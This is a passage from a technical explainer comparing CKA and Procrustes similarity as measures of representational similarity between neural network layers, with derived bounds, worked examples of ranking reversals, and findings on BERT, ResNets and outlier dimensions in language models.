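The factor of two or three comes partly from the scores' different scales. Two single neurons with a correlation of 0.4 have a P of 0.4 and a CKA of 0.16, which differ by a factor of 2.5, yet both scores would rank such pairs identically. The scatter is better evidence of disagreement, but it comes from a narrow set of cases. A Wishart matrix with 1 degree of freedom has rank 1, so one member of every pair had only one dimension. R(S) and R(K_X) are therefore both 1, and the identity reduces to P² = CKA / √R(K_Y). Since R(K_Y) is at most 5, the values of P at any given CKA differ by a factor of at most 1.5. The two scores can disagree much more on layers with many dimensions.

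### Bounds through square-root Gram matrices

A tighter relation appears if CKA's formula is applied to the square roots of the Gram matrices. Call the result q:

q = Tr(K_X^½ K_Y^½) / √(Tr K_X · Tr K_Y)

This is the cosine of the angle between K_X^½ and K_Y^½, because the squared Frobenius norm of K_X^½ is Tr K_X. The numerator is the overlap of the two square roots without any rotation. This overlap is never more than the fidelity, so P ≥ q. P = q when the Gram matrices commute (K_X K_Y = K_Y K_X), which means they have a common set of eigenvectors.

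Harvey and colleagues also derive an upper bound on P from q, using two inequalities that are useful for CKA as well.

**The Powers–Størmer inequality** bounds the distance between square roots by the distance between the original matrices:

‖K_X^½ − K_Y^½‖_F² ≤ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_*

For single numbers a and b, this is (√a − √b)² ≤ |a − b|. It holds because |a − b| = |√a − √b|(√a + √b), and √a + √b is at least as large as |√a − √b|.

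The proof for matrices follows the same idea. Let D be the difference of the two square roots and T their sum, so that K_X − K_Y = ½(DT + TD). Take a unit eigenvector v of D with eigenvalue λ. Then vᵀ(K_X − K_Y)v = λ vᵀTv. Both T + D and T − D are twice a square root, so they have no negative eigenvalues and vᵀTv ≥ |λ|. Therefore |vᵀ(K_X − K_Y)v| ≥ λ². Over an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors of D, the λ² terms sum to ‖D‖_F² and the absolute values sum to at most ‖K_X − K_Y‖_*, so ‖D‖_F² ≤ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_*.

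**The Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality** bounds the same nuclear norm from above by the fidelity F:

‖K_X − K_Y‖_* ≤ √((Tr K_X + Tr K_Y)² − 4F²)

For matrices of trace 1, the right-hand side is 2√(1 − F²). The inequality has a short proof. Let A = X, and let B be Y after the best Procrustes rotation. Then

K_X − K_Y = ½[(A − B)(A + B)ᵀ + (A + B)(A − B)ᵀ]

The nuclear norm of a product is at most the product of the factors' Frobenius norms, so ‖K_X − K_Y‖_* is at most ‖A − B‖_F ‖A + B‖_F. The squares of these two Frobenius norms are Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F and Tr K_X + Tr K_Y + 2F, and their product is the expression under the root.

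To combine the two inequalities, scale both Gram matrices to trace 1, which makes F equal to P. The squared distance between the square roots is then 2 − 2q. Powers–Størmer puts this below ‖K_X − K_Y‖_*, and Fuchs–van de Graaf puts that below 2√(1 − P²). Rearranging gives

q ≤ P ≤ √(1 − (1 − q)²)

In the earlier example of two one-neuron layers, q is 0.81 and P is 0.9, while the upper bound is 0.982.

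Hölder's inequality for matrix norms gives a better upper bound. With both traces still equal to 1, P is the nuclear norm of K_X^½ K_Y^½. Split this product into three factors: K_X^¼, then K_X^¼ K_Y^¼, then K_Y^¼. Hölder's inequality bounds the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm of the middle factor times the 4-norms of the outer two, where the 4-norm is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. The outer factors have 4-norm 1 because the traces are 1. The squared Frobenius norm of the middle factor is Tr(K_X^½ K_Y^½), which is q. Therefore

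q ≤ P ≤ √q

For the two neurons, the new upper bound is exactly 0.9. These bounds don't depend on rank or dimension, and they never differ by more than 0.25. When q is 0.9, for example, P lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

So the very large gaps between P and CKA come from the square root and not from the best rotation, though the rotation is the most visible difference between the two measures. CKA uses the variances of the components and q uses their square roots, so a component with a hundredth of the top variance has a tenth of the top weight in q.

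### Bounds from the distance between Gram matrices

To relate P to ordinary CKA, it helps to know how many dimensions the layers differ in. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, use the effective dimension of K_X − K_Y, which they write as R_Δ. With d for the Procrustes distance and α and β for the traces of K_X and K_Y, they prove that

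α + β − √((α + β)² − R_Δ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F²) ≤ d² ≤ √R_Δ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F

Their paper interprets ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F as an average difference between linear readouts of the two layers, but the bounds hold for any pair of Gram matrices.

The upper bound takes three steps. Because d is also the Bures distance, d² is the smallest value of ‖K_X^½ − K_Y^½ Q‖_F² over all rotations Q, so it is at most the value without a rotation. By Powers–Størmer, that value is at most ‖K_X − K_Y‖_*. By the definition of effective dimension, this nuclear norm equals √R_Δ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F. For the lower bound, put F = (α + β − d²)/2 into the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality and solve for d². (The paper proves that inequality by a longer route, through an operation from quantum theory called the partial trace.)

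The lower bound is exact when both Gram matrices have rank 1. The upper bound is exact when the matrices commute and each shared eigenvector has either the same eigenvalue in both or eigenvalue zero in one of them. The appendix gives a narrower condition than necessary, that every eigenvalue is 0 or 1, because the scalar inequality (√a − √b)² ≤ |a − b| is an equality whenever a = b or either is zero.

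If K_X and K_Y have equal traces, R_Δ is at least 2. The eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y then sum to zero, so the positive ones sum to some t and the negative ones to −t. The nuclear norm is 2t, and the squares of the eigenvalues sum to at most 2t², so R_Δ is at least 4t²/2t² = 2. The minimum occurs when K_X − K_Y has one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

For Gram matrices of trace 1, the nuclear norm of the difference is at most 2, so the Euclidean distance ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F is at most 2/√R_Δ. This limit is 1.41 when R_Δ is 2 and 0.28 when R_Δ is 50, while the Procrustes distance can reach 1.41 in both cases. Harvey and colleagues (2024) tested this with random 50-by-50 matrices from five families, including rank-1 pairs, pairs with common eigenvectors and pairs in which one matrix was a noisy version of the other. When R_Δ was large, the Procrustes distance could be large while the Euclidean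 distance was small. A small Procrustes distance with a large Euclidean distance is impossible at any R_Δ. They conclude that Procrustes distance is the stricter of the two.

### How low P can be when CKA is high

CKA is not the Euclidean distance between Gram matrices of trace 1, so these bounds need converting. Scale each Gram matrix to Frobenius norm 1 instead. Then ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F² = 2(1 − CKA), and the traces become √R(K_X) and √R(K_Y). The squared Procrustes distance between the rescaled layers is

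√R(K_X) + √R(K_Y) − 2P (R(K_X) R(K_Y))^¼

The sum of the first two terms is at least twice their geometric mean, so the whole expression is at least 2(1 − P)(R(K_X) R(K_Y))^¼. The upper bound on d² then gives

1 − P ≤ √( R_Δ (1 − CKA) / (2√(R(K_X) R(K_Y))) )

where R_Δ is the effective dimension of the difference after this scaling. What matters is the size of R_Δ compared with the effective dimensions of the layers. Suppose both layers have effective dimension 50 and their difference has effective dimension 100. The bound becomes 1 − P ≤ √(1 − CKA), so a CKA of 0.99 guarantees that P is at least 0.9. That is far better than the 0.036 from the rank envelope.

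The guarantee weakens when the difference is spread over many more dimensions than the bulk of the variance. Its worst case depends only on the ranks. The rank of K_X − K_Y is at most r_X + r_Y, and R_Δ cannot exceed that. At Frobenius norm 1, the fidelity ‖S‖_* is also at least ‖S‖_F, which is √CKA. Putting both facts into the bound on d² gives, for two layers of rank r,

P ≥ 1 / (1 + √(r(1 − CKA)/CKA))

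For two layers of rank 768, the guaranteed minimum values of P are:

| CKA | Minimum P from the rank envelope | Minimum P from the combined bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.264 |
| 0.999 | 0.036 | 0.533 |
| 0.9999 | 0.036 | 0.783 |

The values in the last column can hardly be improved. For example, two layers can share one component that holds 26.4% of the variance in each, while each layer also has 767 weaker components that hold about 0.1% of its variance apiece and are uncorrelated with everything in the other layer. CKA is then 0.99 even though nearly three quarters of each layer's variance has no counterpart in the other, and P is 0.264. Each layer has an effective dimension of about 14, while their difference has an effective dimension of 1,534.

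A lemma in the appendix of Yamins and Nayebi covers the same ground with the rank of the difference in place of its effective dimension. They stretch one layer by a single factor so that the Gram matrices have equal Frobenius norms, rotate it onto the other layer, and bound the remaining error. Their proof also uses Powers–Størmer. As a share of the target layer's variance, the squared error is at most

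√( 2r(1 − CKA) / R(K_Y) )

where r is now the rank of the difference and Y is the target, which must be at least as wide as the other layer. They summarise the lemma as "High CKA implies low scaled-Procrustes error", but for wide layers CKA must be extremely high. Take a difference of rank 1,536 and a target with effective dimension 50. A CKA of 0.99 then guarantees only that the unexplained share of the variance is no more than 78%, and getting the limit down to 10% takes a CKA of about 0.9998. If the difference has an effective dimension of 100, using that number in place of the rank lowers the limit at a CKA of 0.99 from 78% to 20%.

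The lemma has a stronger version for families of layers with a fixed rank whose nonzero Gram eigenvalues all stay above a positive limit. The squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1 − CKA rather than to its square root. The condition matters because the square root function is infinitely steep at zero. Raising an eigenvalue from 0 to 0.0001 changes its square root by 0.01, but raising it from 1 to 1.0001 changes its square root by only 0.00005. If a layer's variances tail off towards zero, the limit is tiny, so the constant in the stronger bound is large.

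### How low CKA can be when P is high

For a bound in the other direction, scale the Gram matrices to trace 1, so that d² = 2(1 − P). Their squared Frobenius norms are then 1/R(K_X) and 1/R(K_Y), and the squared distance between them is

‖K_X − K_Y‖_F² = 1/R(K_X) + 1/R(K_Y) − 2 CKA / √(R(K_X) R(K_Y))

The first two terms add up to at least 2/√(R(K_X) R(K_Y)), so the right-hand side is at least 2(1 − CKA)/√(R(K_X) R(K_Y)). With both traces equal to 1, the lower bound on d² rearranges to R_Δ ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F² ≤ 4d² − d⁴. Therefore

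1 − CKA ≤ (4d² − d⁴) √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)) / (2R_Δ)

Since 4d² − d⁴ equals 4(1 − P²), this simplifies to

1 − CKA ≤ 2(1 − P²) √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)) / R_Δ

Here, R_Δ is computed from the difference between matrices of trace 1. It equals the R_Δ of the previous conversion if the two layers have the same effective dimension, but otherwise the two values can differ.

The ratio of dimensions is now inverted, so a high P guarantees a high CKA when the difference is spread over many dimensions, but guarantees little when it is concentrated in a few. If R_Δ is twice the geometric mean of the layers' effective dimensions, the bound becomes CKA ≥ P².

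In the worked example, both conversions give usable bounds. The difference between the trace-1 matrices of X and Y has eigenvalues 0.3 and −0.3, so R_Δ = 2. Since P² = 0.9, CKA must be at least 0.83, and its true value is 0.857. The bound from CKA to P is looser. When the matrices are scaled to Frobenius norm 1, R_Δ is 1.86 and P must be at least 0.72, while its true value is 0.949.

In wide layers the bound on CKA can be vacuous. Suppose two layers have the same 768 components. One component has 0.75% of the variance in X and 5% in Y, and the other 767 divide the rest equally in each layer. P is 0.990. The effective dimensions are about 746 and 272, but R_Δ is only about 4 because the layers differ mainly in one component. The bound is then 1 − CKA ≤ 4.3, which always holds because CKA is never negative. The actual CKA is 0.72. The change in one component lowers it this much because the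 other components each have such a small share of the variance that they contribute little once squared.

This example qualifies the claim that Procrustes distance is the stricter measure. The Euclidean distance between the two trace-1 Gram matrices is small, at 0.043, but CKA measures their difference relative to their Frobenius norms, which are only 0.037 and 0.061. Harvey and colleagues (2024) present their result as formalising an observation by Nathan Cloos and colleagues that high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA in practical settings. The inequality alone does not imply that pattern for CKA. For that pattern to hold, the layers must also differ in enough dimensions relative to the number that carry their variance, which depends on the networks and inputs being compared.

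## Why the two measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders

The bounds allow one pair of layers to score higher than another on CKA but lower on Procrustes similarity, P. This happens because CKA adds up the squared singular values of the cross-covariance S, whereas Procrustes similarity adds up the singular values themselves (the nuclear norm). Suppose two layers have one strong matching direction, with a singular value of 0.4, and ten weak ones, with singular values of 0.04 each. The ten weak directions together contribute 0.4 to the nuclear norm, as much as the strong one, but they contribute only 0.016 to the sum of squares, compared with 0.16 from the strong one. CKA therefore depends mostly on the match along the strongest directions. Yamins and Nayebi use this difference in weighting to explain why the two scores, which are equal when CKA is 1, can differ when CKA is lower.

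### Layers with the same principal components

Ding and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified case in which two activation matrices have the same singular vectors but different singular values. The two layers then have the same principal components, meaning the same patterns across the inputs, but divide their variance among them differently. As before, aᵢ and bᵢ are component i's share of the variance in each layer. The singular values of the normalised activation matrices are √aᵢ and √bᵢ, so the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of (√aᵢ − √bᵢ)², which is quadratic in the singular values.

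The singular values of S are √(aᵢbᵢ), which gives

P = Σ √(aᵢbᵢ)

CKA = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

So CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two spectra. Each aᵢ and bᵢ is a squared singular value, so each product aᵢbᵢ has degree four in the singular values. Ding and colleagues conclude that the largest singular values dominate CKA and make it insensitive to meaningful differences in the smaller ones.

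The powers alone do not show how much each component counts, because CKA divides one quartic expression by another. For small changes we can work out the weights exactly. Let the variance of component i grow by a fraction εᵢ, and expand both scores to second order:

1 − P ≈ ⅛ × the variance of the εᵢ, with weights aᵢ

1 − CKA ≈ ½ × the variance of the εᵢ, with weights aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

Both scores ignore overall scale, so growing every component by the same fraction changes neither score, and what matters is the variance of the εᵢ. A component with a tenth of the top component's variance has a tenth of the top component's weight in Procrustes similarity and a hundredth in CKA. Because CKA gives large components more weight, it is also more sensitive than Procrustes similarity to some changes in the top component, so it is not simply the more lenient measure.

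### The condition for a reversal

The exact identity from the last section tells us when two pairs swap places, whether or not the layers have any components in common. Write it as

P² = CKA × g, where g = R(S) / √(R(K_X) R(K_Y))

The factor g is large when the layers' covariation is spread over many directions compared with their variance. Suppose pair 1 has the higher CKA. Pair 2 has the higher Procrustes similarity if CKA₁g₁ < CKA₂g₂, which rearranges to

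g₂ / g₁ > CKA₁ / CKA₂

The pair with the higher CKA has the lower Procrustes similarity when its g is smaller than the other pair's by a factor greater than the ratio of the two CKA scores. If the CKA scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the values of g must differ by more than a factor of 3. If the scores are 0.98 and 0.97, a difference of just over 1% is enough. Rankings are therefore easiest to reverse among pairs that all have high CKA.

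### Three examples

The reference layer has six components, one with half of the variance and five with a tenth each. Candidate A keeps only the top component. Candidate B keeps all six but gives each 1/6 of the variance.

For A, only one term of each sum is nonzero. Procrustes similarity is √0.5 = 0.707. The squares of the reference's variances sum to 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.3, so CKA is 0.5/√0.3 = 0.913. For B, Procrustes similarity is (√0.5 + 5√0.1)/√6 = 0.934, and CKA is (1/6)/√(0.3/6) = 0.745. The reference is therefore closer to A by CKA, even though A has lost five of the reference's six directions, and closer to B, which has kept all six, by Procrustes similarity.

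A and B meet the condition for a reversal. For A, S has one nonzero singular value, so g is 1/√3.33 = 0.548. For B, R(S) is 5.24 and g is 1.171. So g is 2.14 times as large for B as for A, well above the CKA ratio of 1.22.

Suppose deleting components from a layer keeps a share v of its variance and a share w of the sum of its components' squared variances. The reduced layer's Procrustes similarity to the original is then √v, and its CKA is √w. For Candidate A, v is 0.5 and w is 0.25/0.3, or 0.833, so Procrustes similarity is 0.707 and CKA is 0.913. Deleting the top component and keeping the other five would also give a Procrustes similarity of 0.707, but a CKA of only 0.408.

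With the same reference, suppose one candidate keeps the top component exactly but replaces the five weak ones with new components, each with a variance of 0.1 and uncorrelated with everything in the reference. Its Procrustes similarity is 0.5 and its CKA is 0.25/0.3 = 0.833. A second candidate that keeps the five weak components but has a new top one also has a Procrustes similarity of 0.5, but its CKA is only 0.05/0.3 = 0.167.

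When new components take over the variances of the old ones in this way, Procrustes similarity equals the kept components' share of the total variance, and CKA equals their share of the sum of squared variances. The two candidates tie on Procrustes similarity because the top component has half of the variance. A slight change to the reference makes the two measures rank the candidates in opposite orders. If the top component has 0.49 of the variance and the others have 0.102 each, the candidate that keeps the top component scores 0.49 on Procrustes similarity and the other scores 0.51. Their CKA scores are 0.822 and 0.178, respectively.

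The reference layer has 1,000 components with equal variance. In the first candidate, 10% of every component's variance moves to a single component, which ends up with about 10.1% of the total, while the others keep 0.09% each. Its Procrustes similarity to the reference is 0.958, but its CKA is only 0.302. The second candidate lacks half of the components and scores 0.707 on both measures. CKA therefore ranks the second candidate higher, even though it has lost 500 directions and the first has kept all 1,000. Procrustes similarity ranks the first higher.

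Because CKA squares the variances, the outlier supplies 93% of the candidate's sum of squares. If the layer has n components and a fraction f of the variance moves onto one of them, then

CKA = 1 / √(1 + (n − 1)f²)

With 1,000 components, CKA has already fallen to 0.71 when f is about 3%. If f is held at 10% while n grows, CKA falls towards zero, but Procrustes similarity never falls below √(1 − f), or 0.949. A pair can therefore have high Procrustes similarity and low CKA.

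| Reference | Candidate | CKA | Procrustes similarity | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component of 0.5, five of 0.1 | Top component only | 0.913 | 0.707 | 0.548 |
| Same | All six made equal | 0.745 | 0.934 | 1.171 |
| Same | Five weak components replaced | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Same | Top component replaced | 0.167 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 1,000 equal components | 10% of variance moved onto one | 0.302 | 0.958 | 3.041 |
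| Same | Half the components deleted | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The table also shows a reversal between two cases not compared in the examples. Replacing the five weak components gives a higher CKA than flattening the spectrum (0.833 against 0.745) but a Procrustes similarity only slightly more than half as high.

All three examples involve a strong component, but the rankings can reverse without one. Suppose every layer has 100 components of equal variance. In one pair of layers, 50 components match perfectly and the other 50 are unrelated. In another pair, all 100 components match with a correlation of 0.6. When variances are equal, Procrustes similarity is the average of the correlations and CKA is the average of their squares. The first pair therefore scores 0.5 on both measures, while the second scores 0.6 on Procrustes similarity and 0.36 on CKA. Equalising the component variances in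 each layer before the comparison would not make the two measures agree, because CKA would still score a few exact matches higher than many approximate ones.

### A reversal between layers of BERT

Ding and colleagues found a reversal in trained networks when they compared five pairs of BERT-base models, trained from different random initial weights, and averaged the results. By CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. By Procrustes distance, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 only when compared with layers of its own model that were four or five steps away. So whether a three-layer difference in depth matters more than a different random start depends on the measure.

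A likely reason is that models with different random starts agree mostly on their strong components. Ding and colleagues suggest that a random start adds noise mainly to the unimportant components, which neighbouring layers of one network preserve more easily. They use this to explain how CCA behaves, but the same noise would also reduce g for layers from different models by concentrating their covariation in fewer directions. Procrustes similarity would then fall more than CKA.

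### Dominant data points in image networks

As in the third example, trained networks often have a few components that are much stronger than the rest. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found an extreme case in ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. They plotted the CKA between all pairs of layers in a network as a heatmap. In very wide or deep networks, the heatmap had a large square where many consecutive layers had very similar representations, which they called the block structure. The block structure appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, and even narrow networks developed it when trained on less data.

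Inside the block, one principal component accounted for most of the variance, and it was nearly the same in every layer. As that component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' top components, and the other components have almost no effect. Removing the top component from each layer nearly eliminated the block. Between networks with different random initializations, the block's layers had low CKA because the top component differed from network to network.

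In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component to a small set of images. They measured how far each test image lay along the top component, and a few images had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one ResNet-164 these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another, which differed only in its random start, they had white ones. Plain images filled with the same colour as these backgrounds produced even larger activations. When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. These images also affected CKA with other kernels, though linear CKA produced especially strong blocks.

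Such a component would also dominate Procrustes similarity. Suppose the top component holds 80% of the variance in each layer. If two layers share it exactly, their Procrustes similarity is at least 0.8, regardless of the other components. If the top component of each layer is unrelated to everything in the other layer, their Procrustes similarity is at most 0.2. A heatmap of Procrustes similarity would therefore also show high scores inside the block and low scores between networks. The two measures differ most when the top component holds a small part of the variance but most of the squared variance, as the outlier does in the third example.

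### Outlier dimensions in language models

Language models can also have very strong components. Each row of a language model's activation matrix usually represents one token, which is a word or piece of a word. In many models, a few neurons, called outlier dimensions, have far larger activations than the rest.

Suppose a layer has five such dimensions, one with 9% of the variance and four with 2.5% each, while 1,000 others share the remaining 81% equally and no dimensions are correlated. Deleting the top five leaves a Procrustes similarity to the original of √0.81, or 0.90. But it removes about 94% of the sum of squared variances, so CKA falls to 0.24. In a real layer the remaining variance is less even, so CKA would fall less.

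*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how changes to the input text spread through language models, removes these dimensions before computing CKA. It ranks dimensions by their variance on the unchanged text and drops the top five from both activation matrices. In a layer like the hypothetical one above, this could change the CKA scores far more than it would change Procrustes similarity.

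Variance is often most concentrated in the middle of the network. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In all eight, effective dimension fell to its lower limit in the middle layers and rose again in the final ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50–90% of the middle-layer variance in models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations reach about 8,000. But Llama-3-8B, whose largest activations were only 30 to 40, needed hundreds of components at every depth, although Chakraborty and colleagues saw the middle-layer drop in Llama models too.

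The choice of tokens may explain the difference. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the extreme values occur in a few fixed dimensions and on particular tokens, mainly those at the start of the text and those with little meaning, such as full stops. These tokens correspond to the blue or white images in the ResNets. One component can dominate a layer's activation matrix when these tokens are included, but may not when they are left out.

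*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) provides direct evidence that strong components control CKA in language models. It compared each layer of two Llama 2 chat models with its neighbours. The top component hardly changed from layer to layer, and the similarity of the top three components largely determined CKA.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found the same problem when comparing different models. To train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the internal activations of the larger Qwen3-4B, they used CKA to look for matching layers. Before any training, CKA between the two models' middle layers averaged 0.98 and reached 0.99, even though the small model solved about 24% of the problems in a mathematics test and the large one 83%. The scores varied little between pairings of middle layers, while CKA between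 the models' last layers was 0.38. A few dimensions with massive activations dominated the middle-layer scores. Removing them changed which layers matched best and brought the pairings closer to those that relative depth would suggest.

In this situation, we can infer little about Procrustes similarity from a CKA of 0.99. In the earlier example with 768 components, one shared component with 26.4% of the variance was enough to produce that score, even though the other components were unrelated. When many pairings have a CKA of about 0.98, tiny differences in g determine whether Procrustes similarity gives the same best match as CKA.

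### When the orders must agree

Both measures rank a perfect match first and an unrelated pair last. They also rank two pairs in the same order whenever g is the same for both. For layers with a single neuron, g is always 1. It is also close to 1 if one component holds nearly all of the variance in each layer, unless the two top components are almost unrelated. When g is close to 1 for this reason, the measures agree because both depend mostly on the top components.

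Both measures always rank successive deletions from one layer in the same order. Each further deletion lowers both the share of variance that remains and the share of squared variance, so both scores fall. The measures can disagree only when we compare a deletion with some other change. In their deletion test on BERT, Ding and colleagues compare the effect of deletions with the distance between models that have different random starts.

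With two shared components, both measures rank candidates in the same order if the candidates differ from the reference in the same direction. For example, the more variance a candidate shifts from the first component to the second, the lower both of its scores are. The rankings can disagree when candidates differ from the reference in opposite directions. In the worked example from the first section, the rectangle X has variances of 0.8 and 0.2, and comparing it with the square Y gives a Procrustes similarity of 0.949 and a CKA of 0.857. Comparing X with the line we get by flattening it onto its longer axis gives a Procrustes similarity of 0.894 and a CKA of 0.970, so the square is more similar to X by Procrustes similarity but the line is more similar by CKA.

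The two measures also rank small changes to a layer in the same order, apart from near ties, when all the layer's components have equal variance. The weights in the two second-order formulas are then identical, and 1 − CKA is about four times 1 − P. A change is small here if no component's variance changes by a large fraction. The change in the third example is not small, because the outlier's variance grows about a hundredfold.

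Outside these cases, the bounds are of little use for predicting how Procrustes ranks pairs of wide layers from their CKA. For layers of rank 768, a CKA of 0.9999 guarantees a Procrustes similarity of at least 0.783. Another pair of the same rank is certain to score below 0.783 only if its CKA is below about 0.0008.

### Why neither order is wrong in itself

Each ranking is correct for the quantity its measure computes, but neither measure accounts for how the network uses a direction. In the second example, replacing the top component would matter little if that component encoded a background colour that later layers ignored, but a lot if it separated the classes.

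In a 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets with a penalty that applied whenever the top component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The block structure in the networks' CKA scores disappeared, but their accuracy did not fall, and it rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their accuracy evidently did not depend on the component that had dominated their CKA scores, though the researchers warn that the penalty may have affected training in other ways.

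Some dimensions in the last layer of a language model have extreme values for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that these outlier dimensions, which many different models develop, push the model towards predicting frequent words. Centring removes the constant part of such a dimension, so only its variation from token to token affects either score. Someone studying word-frequency effects would still have good reason to give that variation a large weight.

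Yang and colleagues also left the massive dimensions out of the training target. The small model's final score on the mathematics test was then 5.6%, compared with 11.3% when they were included. This suggests that the dimensions were useful and not just getting in the way, but the evidence is weak because both runs ended well below the roughly 25% that the model scored before training.

Weak components may hold noise from the random initialization, as Ding and colleagues suggest, or information that the network needs. We can't tell from a component's size in the activation matrix whether the network needs it, because the next layer's weights can amplify a weak direction or cancel a strong one.

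## What each measure says about linear readouts

Whether a weak component matters depends on what later layers extract from it. The simplest model of this extraction is a linear readout, a weighted sum of a layer's neuron activations that gives one number per input. Harvey and colleagues (2024) compare two networks by fitting a readout of the same target to each and measuring how well the two outputs agree. With one fitting method, the average agreement equals linear CKA. Procrustes distance limits how much the two readouts can differ on average.

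### Fitting the readouts

A target z is a list of M numbers, one for each input, such as the size of the main object in each image. The readout from X is Xw, where w holds one weight per neuron. The framework chooses the weights that maximise

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term grows as the readout lines up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the positive definite matrix G determines what it penalises. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights, w* = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz. Fitting Y in the same way gives weights v*, and the inner product of Xw* and Yv* measures how closely the two networks' readouts agree on this target.

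Harvey and colleagues mostly use G = aC_X + bI, where C_X = XᵀX/M is the covariance matrix of X's neurons. The a term penalises the variance of the readout, which they compare to the energy a downstream neuron uses. The b term penalises the squared weights, which they compare to the resources needed to maintain strong synapses. With a = 1 and b = λ, this is ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

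### CKA as average agreement

To get CKA, set a to zero, so that the penalty applies only to the weights. The best weights are then Xᵀz/(bM), and the readout is K_X z/(bM). Its value for each input is a sum of the target values of all inputs, weighted by the entries of the Gram matrix. Apart from constants, the inner product of the two readouts is

zᵀK_X K_Y z = Σᵢⱼ (K_X K_Y)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ

Now suppose that the target is random, with uncorrelated values at different inputs and a variance of 1 at each input. The average of zᵢzⱼ is then 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same, so only the diagonal terms remain. Their sum is Tr(K_X K_Y). Applying the same argument to each network paired with itself gives ‖K_X‖_F² and ‖K_Y‖_F². Dividing the first average by the square root of the product of the other two cancels the constants and leaves

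Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F) = CKA

CKA averages before dividing, so it can differ from the average cosine between the two readouts. For the rectangle X and the square Y from the first section, both networks' readouts perfectly reproduce the contrast between right and left, and also the contrast between top and bottom, so the cosine is 1 for either target. For mixtures of the two contrasts, the cosine lies between 0.8 and 1, and with Gaussian targets it averages about 0.90. CKA is lower, at 0.857. It would still be 0.857 if every target were a multiple of one contrast or the other, even though the cosine would then always be 1. CKA is below 1 in that case because X's readout of the right-left contrast is four times as large as its readout of the top-bottom contrast, whereas Y's two readouts are equally large.

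### What the penalty assumes

These readouts are penalized only for their weights, so they can overshoot the target and are not the best predictions of z. If a component has variance c per input, the readout multiplies the target's pattern along that component by c/b, so high-variance components dominate the output even when the target depends equally on all components.

Ridge regression multiplies the same pattern by c/(c + λ). When λ is much smaller than c, this factor is close to 1 and the readout recovers the pattern almost fully. When λ is much larger than every component's variance, the factor is about c/λ, so it is proportional to c, as in CKA. CKA therefore describes ridge readouts under very heavy regularisation.

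*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) had already defined a distance based on ridge readouts as the largest difference between two networks' predictions over all targets of limited size. Its formula gives an upper bound on that difference, because the proof takes the maximum separately for each input. Harvey and colleagues show that the formula is an average over uncorrelated targets, like CKA but without dividing by the size of the readouts.

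Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested how well several measures tracked differences between fitted readouts. They gave 5,000 ImageNet photographs random labels, fitted ridge regressions to the representations of 37 pretrained networks, and compared the predictions on 3,000 other images. For every penalty they tried, the GULP distance with that penalty ranked the pairs of networks more accurately than CKA did. Independent random labels are uncorrelated targets of equal variance, which is the assumption that makes CKA an average over readouts. The penalty therefore matters even under this assumption, but the experiment doesn't show which measure would do better on meaningful labels.

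### What Procrustes distance guarantees

The theorem about Procrustes distance concerns the difference between the readouts instead of their normalised inner product. With the same random targets and a penalty on the weights alone, the average squared difference is the squared Frobenius distance between the two Gram matrices, each divided by bM. If b is the total variance per input of the layer in question, both scaled matrices have trace 1, and the matching Procrustes distance is the usual normalised one, d. Call the average squared difference D². The bounds proved earlier then become

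d⁴ / R_Δ ≤ D² ≤ (4d² − d⁴) / R_Δ

where R_Δ is the effective dimension of the difference between the scaled Gram matrices. Since R_Δ is at least 2, D can never exceed 1.41d. A small Procrustes distance therefore always means that the readouts differ little on average.

How tightly a small D limits d depends on R_Δ. When D is 0.1, the left-hand inequality limits d to 0.38 if R_Δ is 2, but only to 1.19 if R_Δ is 200, which is not far below the 1.41 of two unrelated layers. Many small differences in weak directions can add up to a large Procrustes distance even though the readouts, which depend mostly on strong directions, hardly change.

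Harvey and colleagues' simulation with 50-by-50 matrices, each standing for a Gram matrix on 50 inputs, followed this pattern. In one of the five families, the paired matrices had unrelated eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues ranged from very uneven to nearly equal. D follows directly from the Gram matrices, so the researchers fitted no readouts. They also used no trained networks, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show which values of R_Δ are common in practice.

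With other penalties, the theorem applies to a different Procrustes distance. For ridge regression, that distance compares activations after rescaling each component's variance from c to c/(c + λ), so the theorem does not bound how much ridge readouts differ in terms of the usual Procrustes distance.

### Reading Procrustes distance as a transfer of weights

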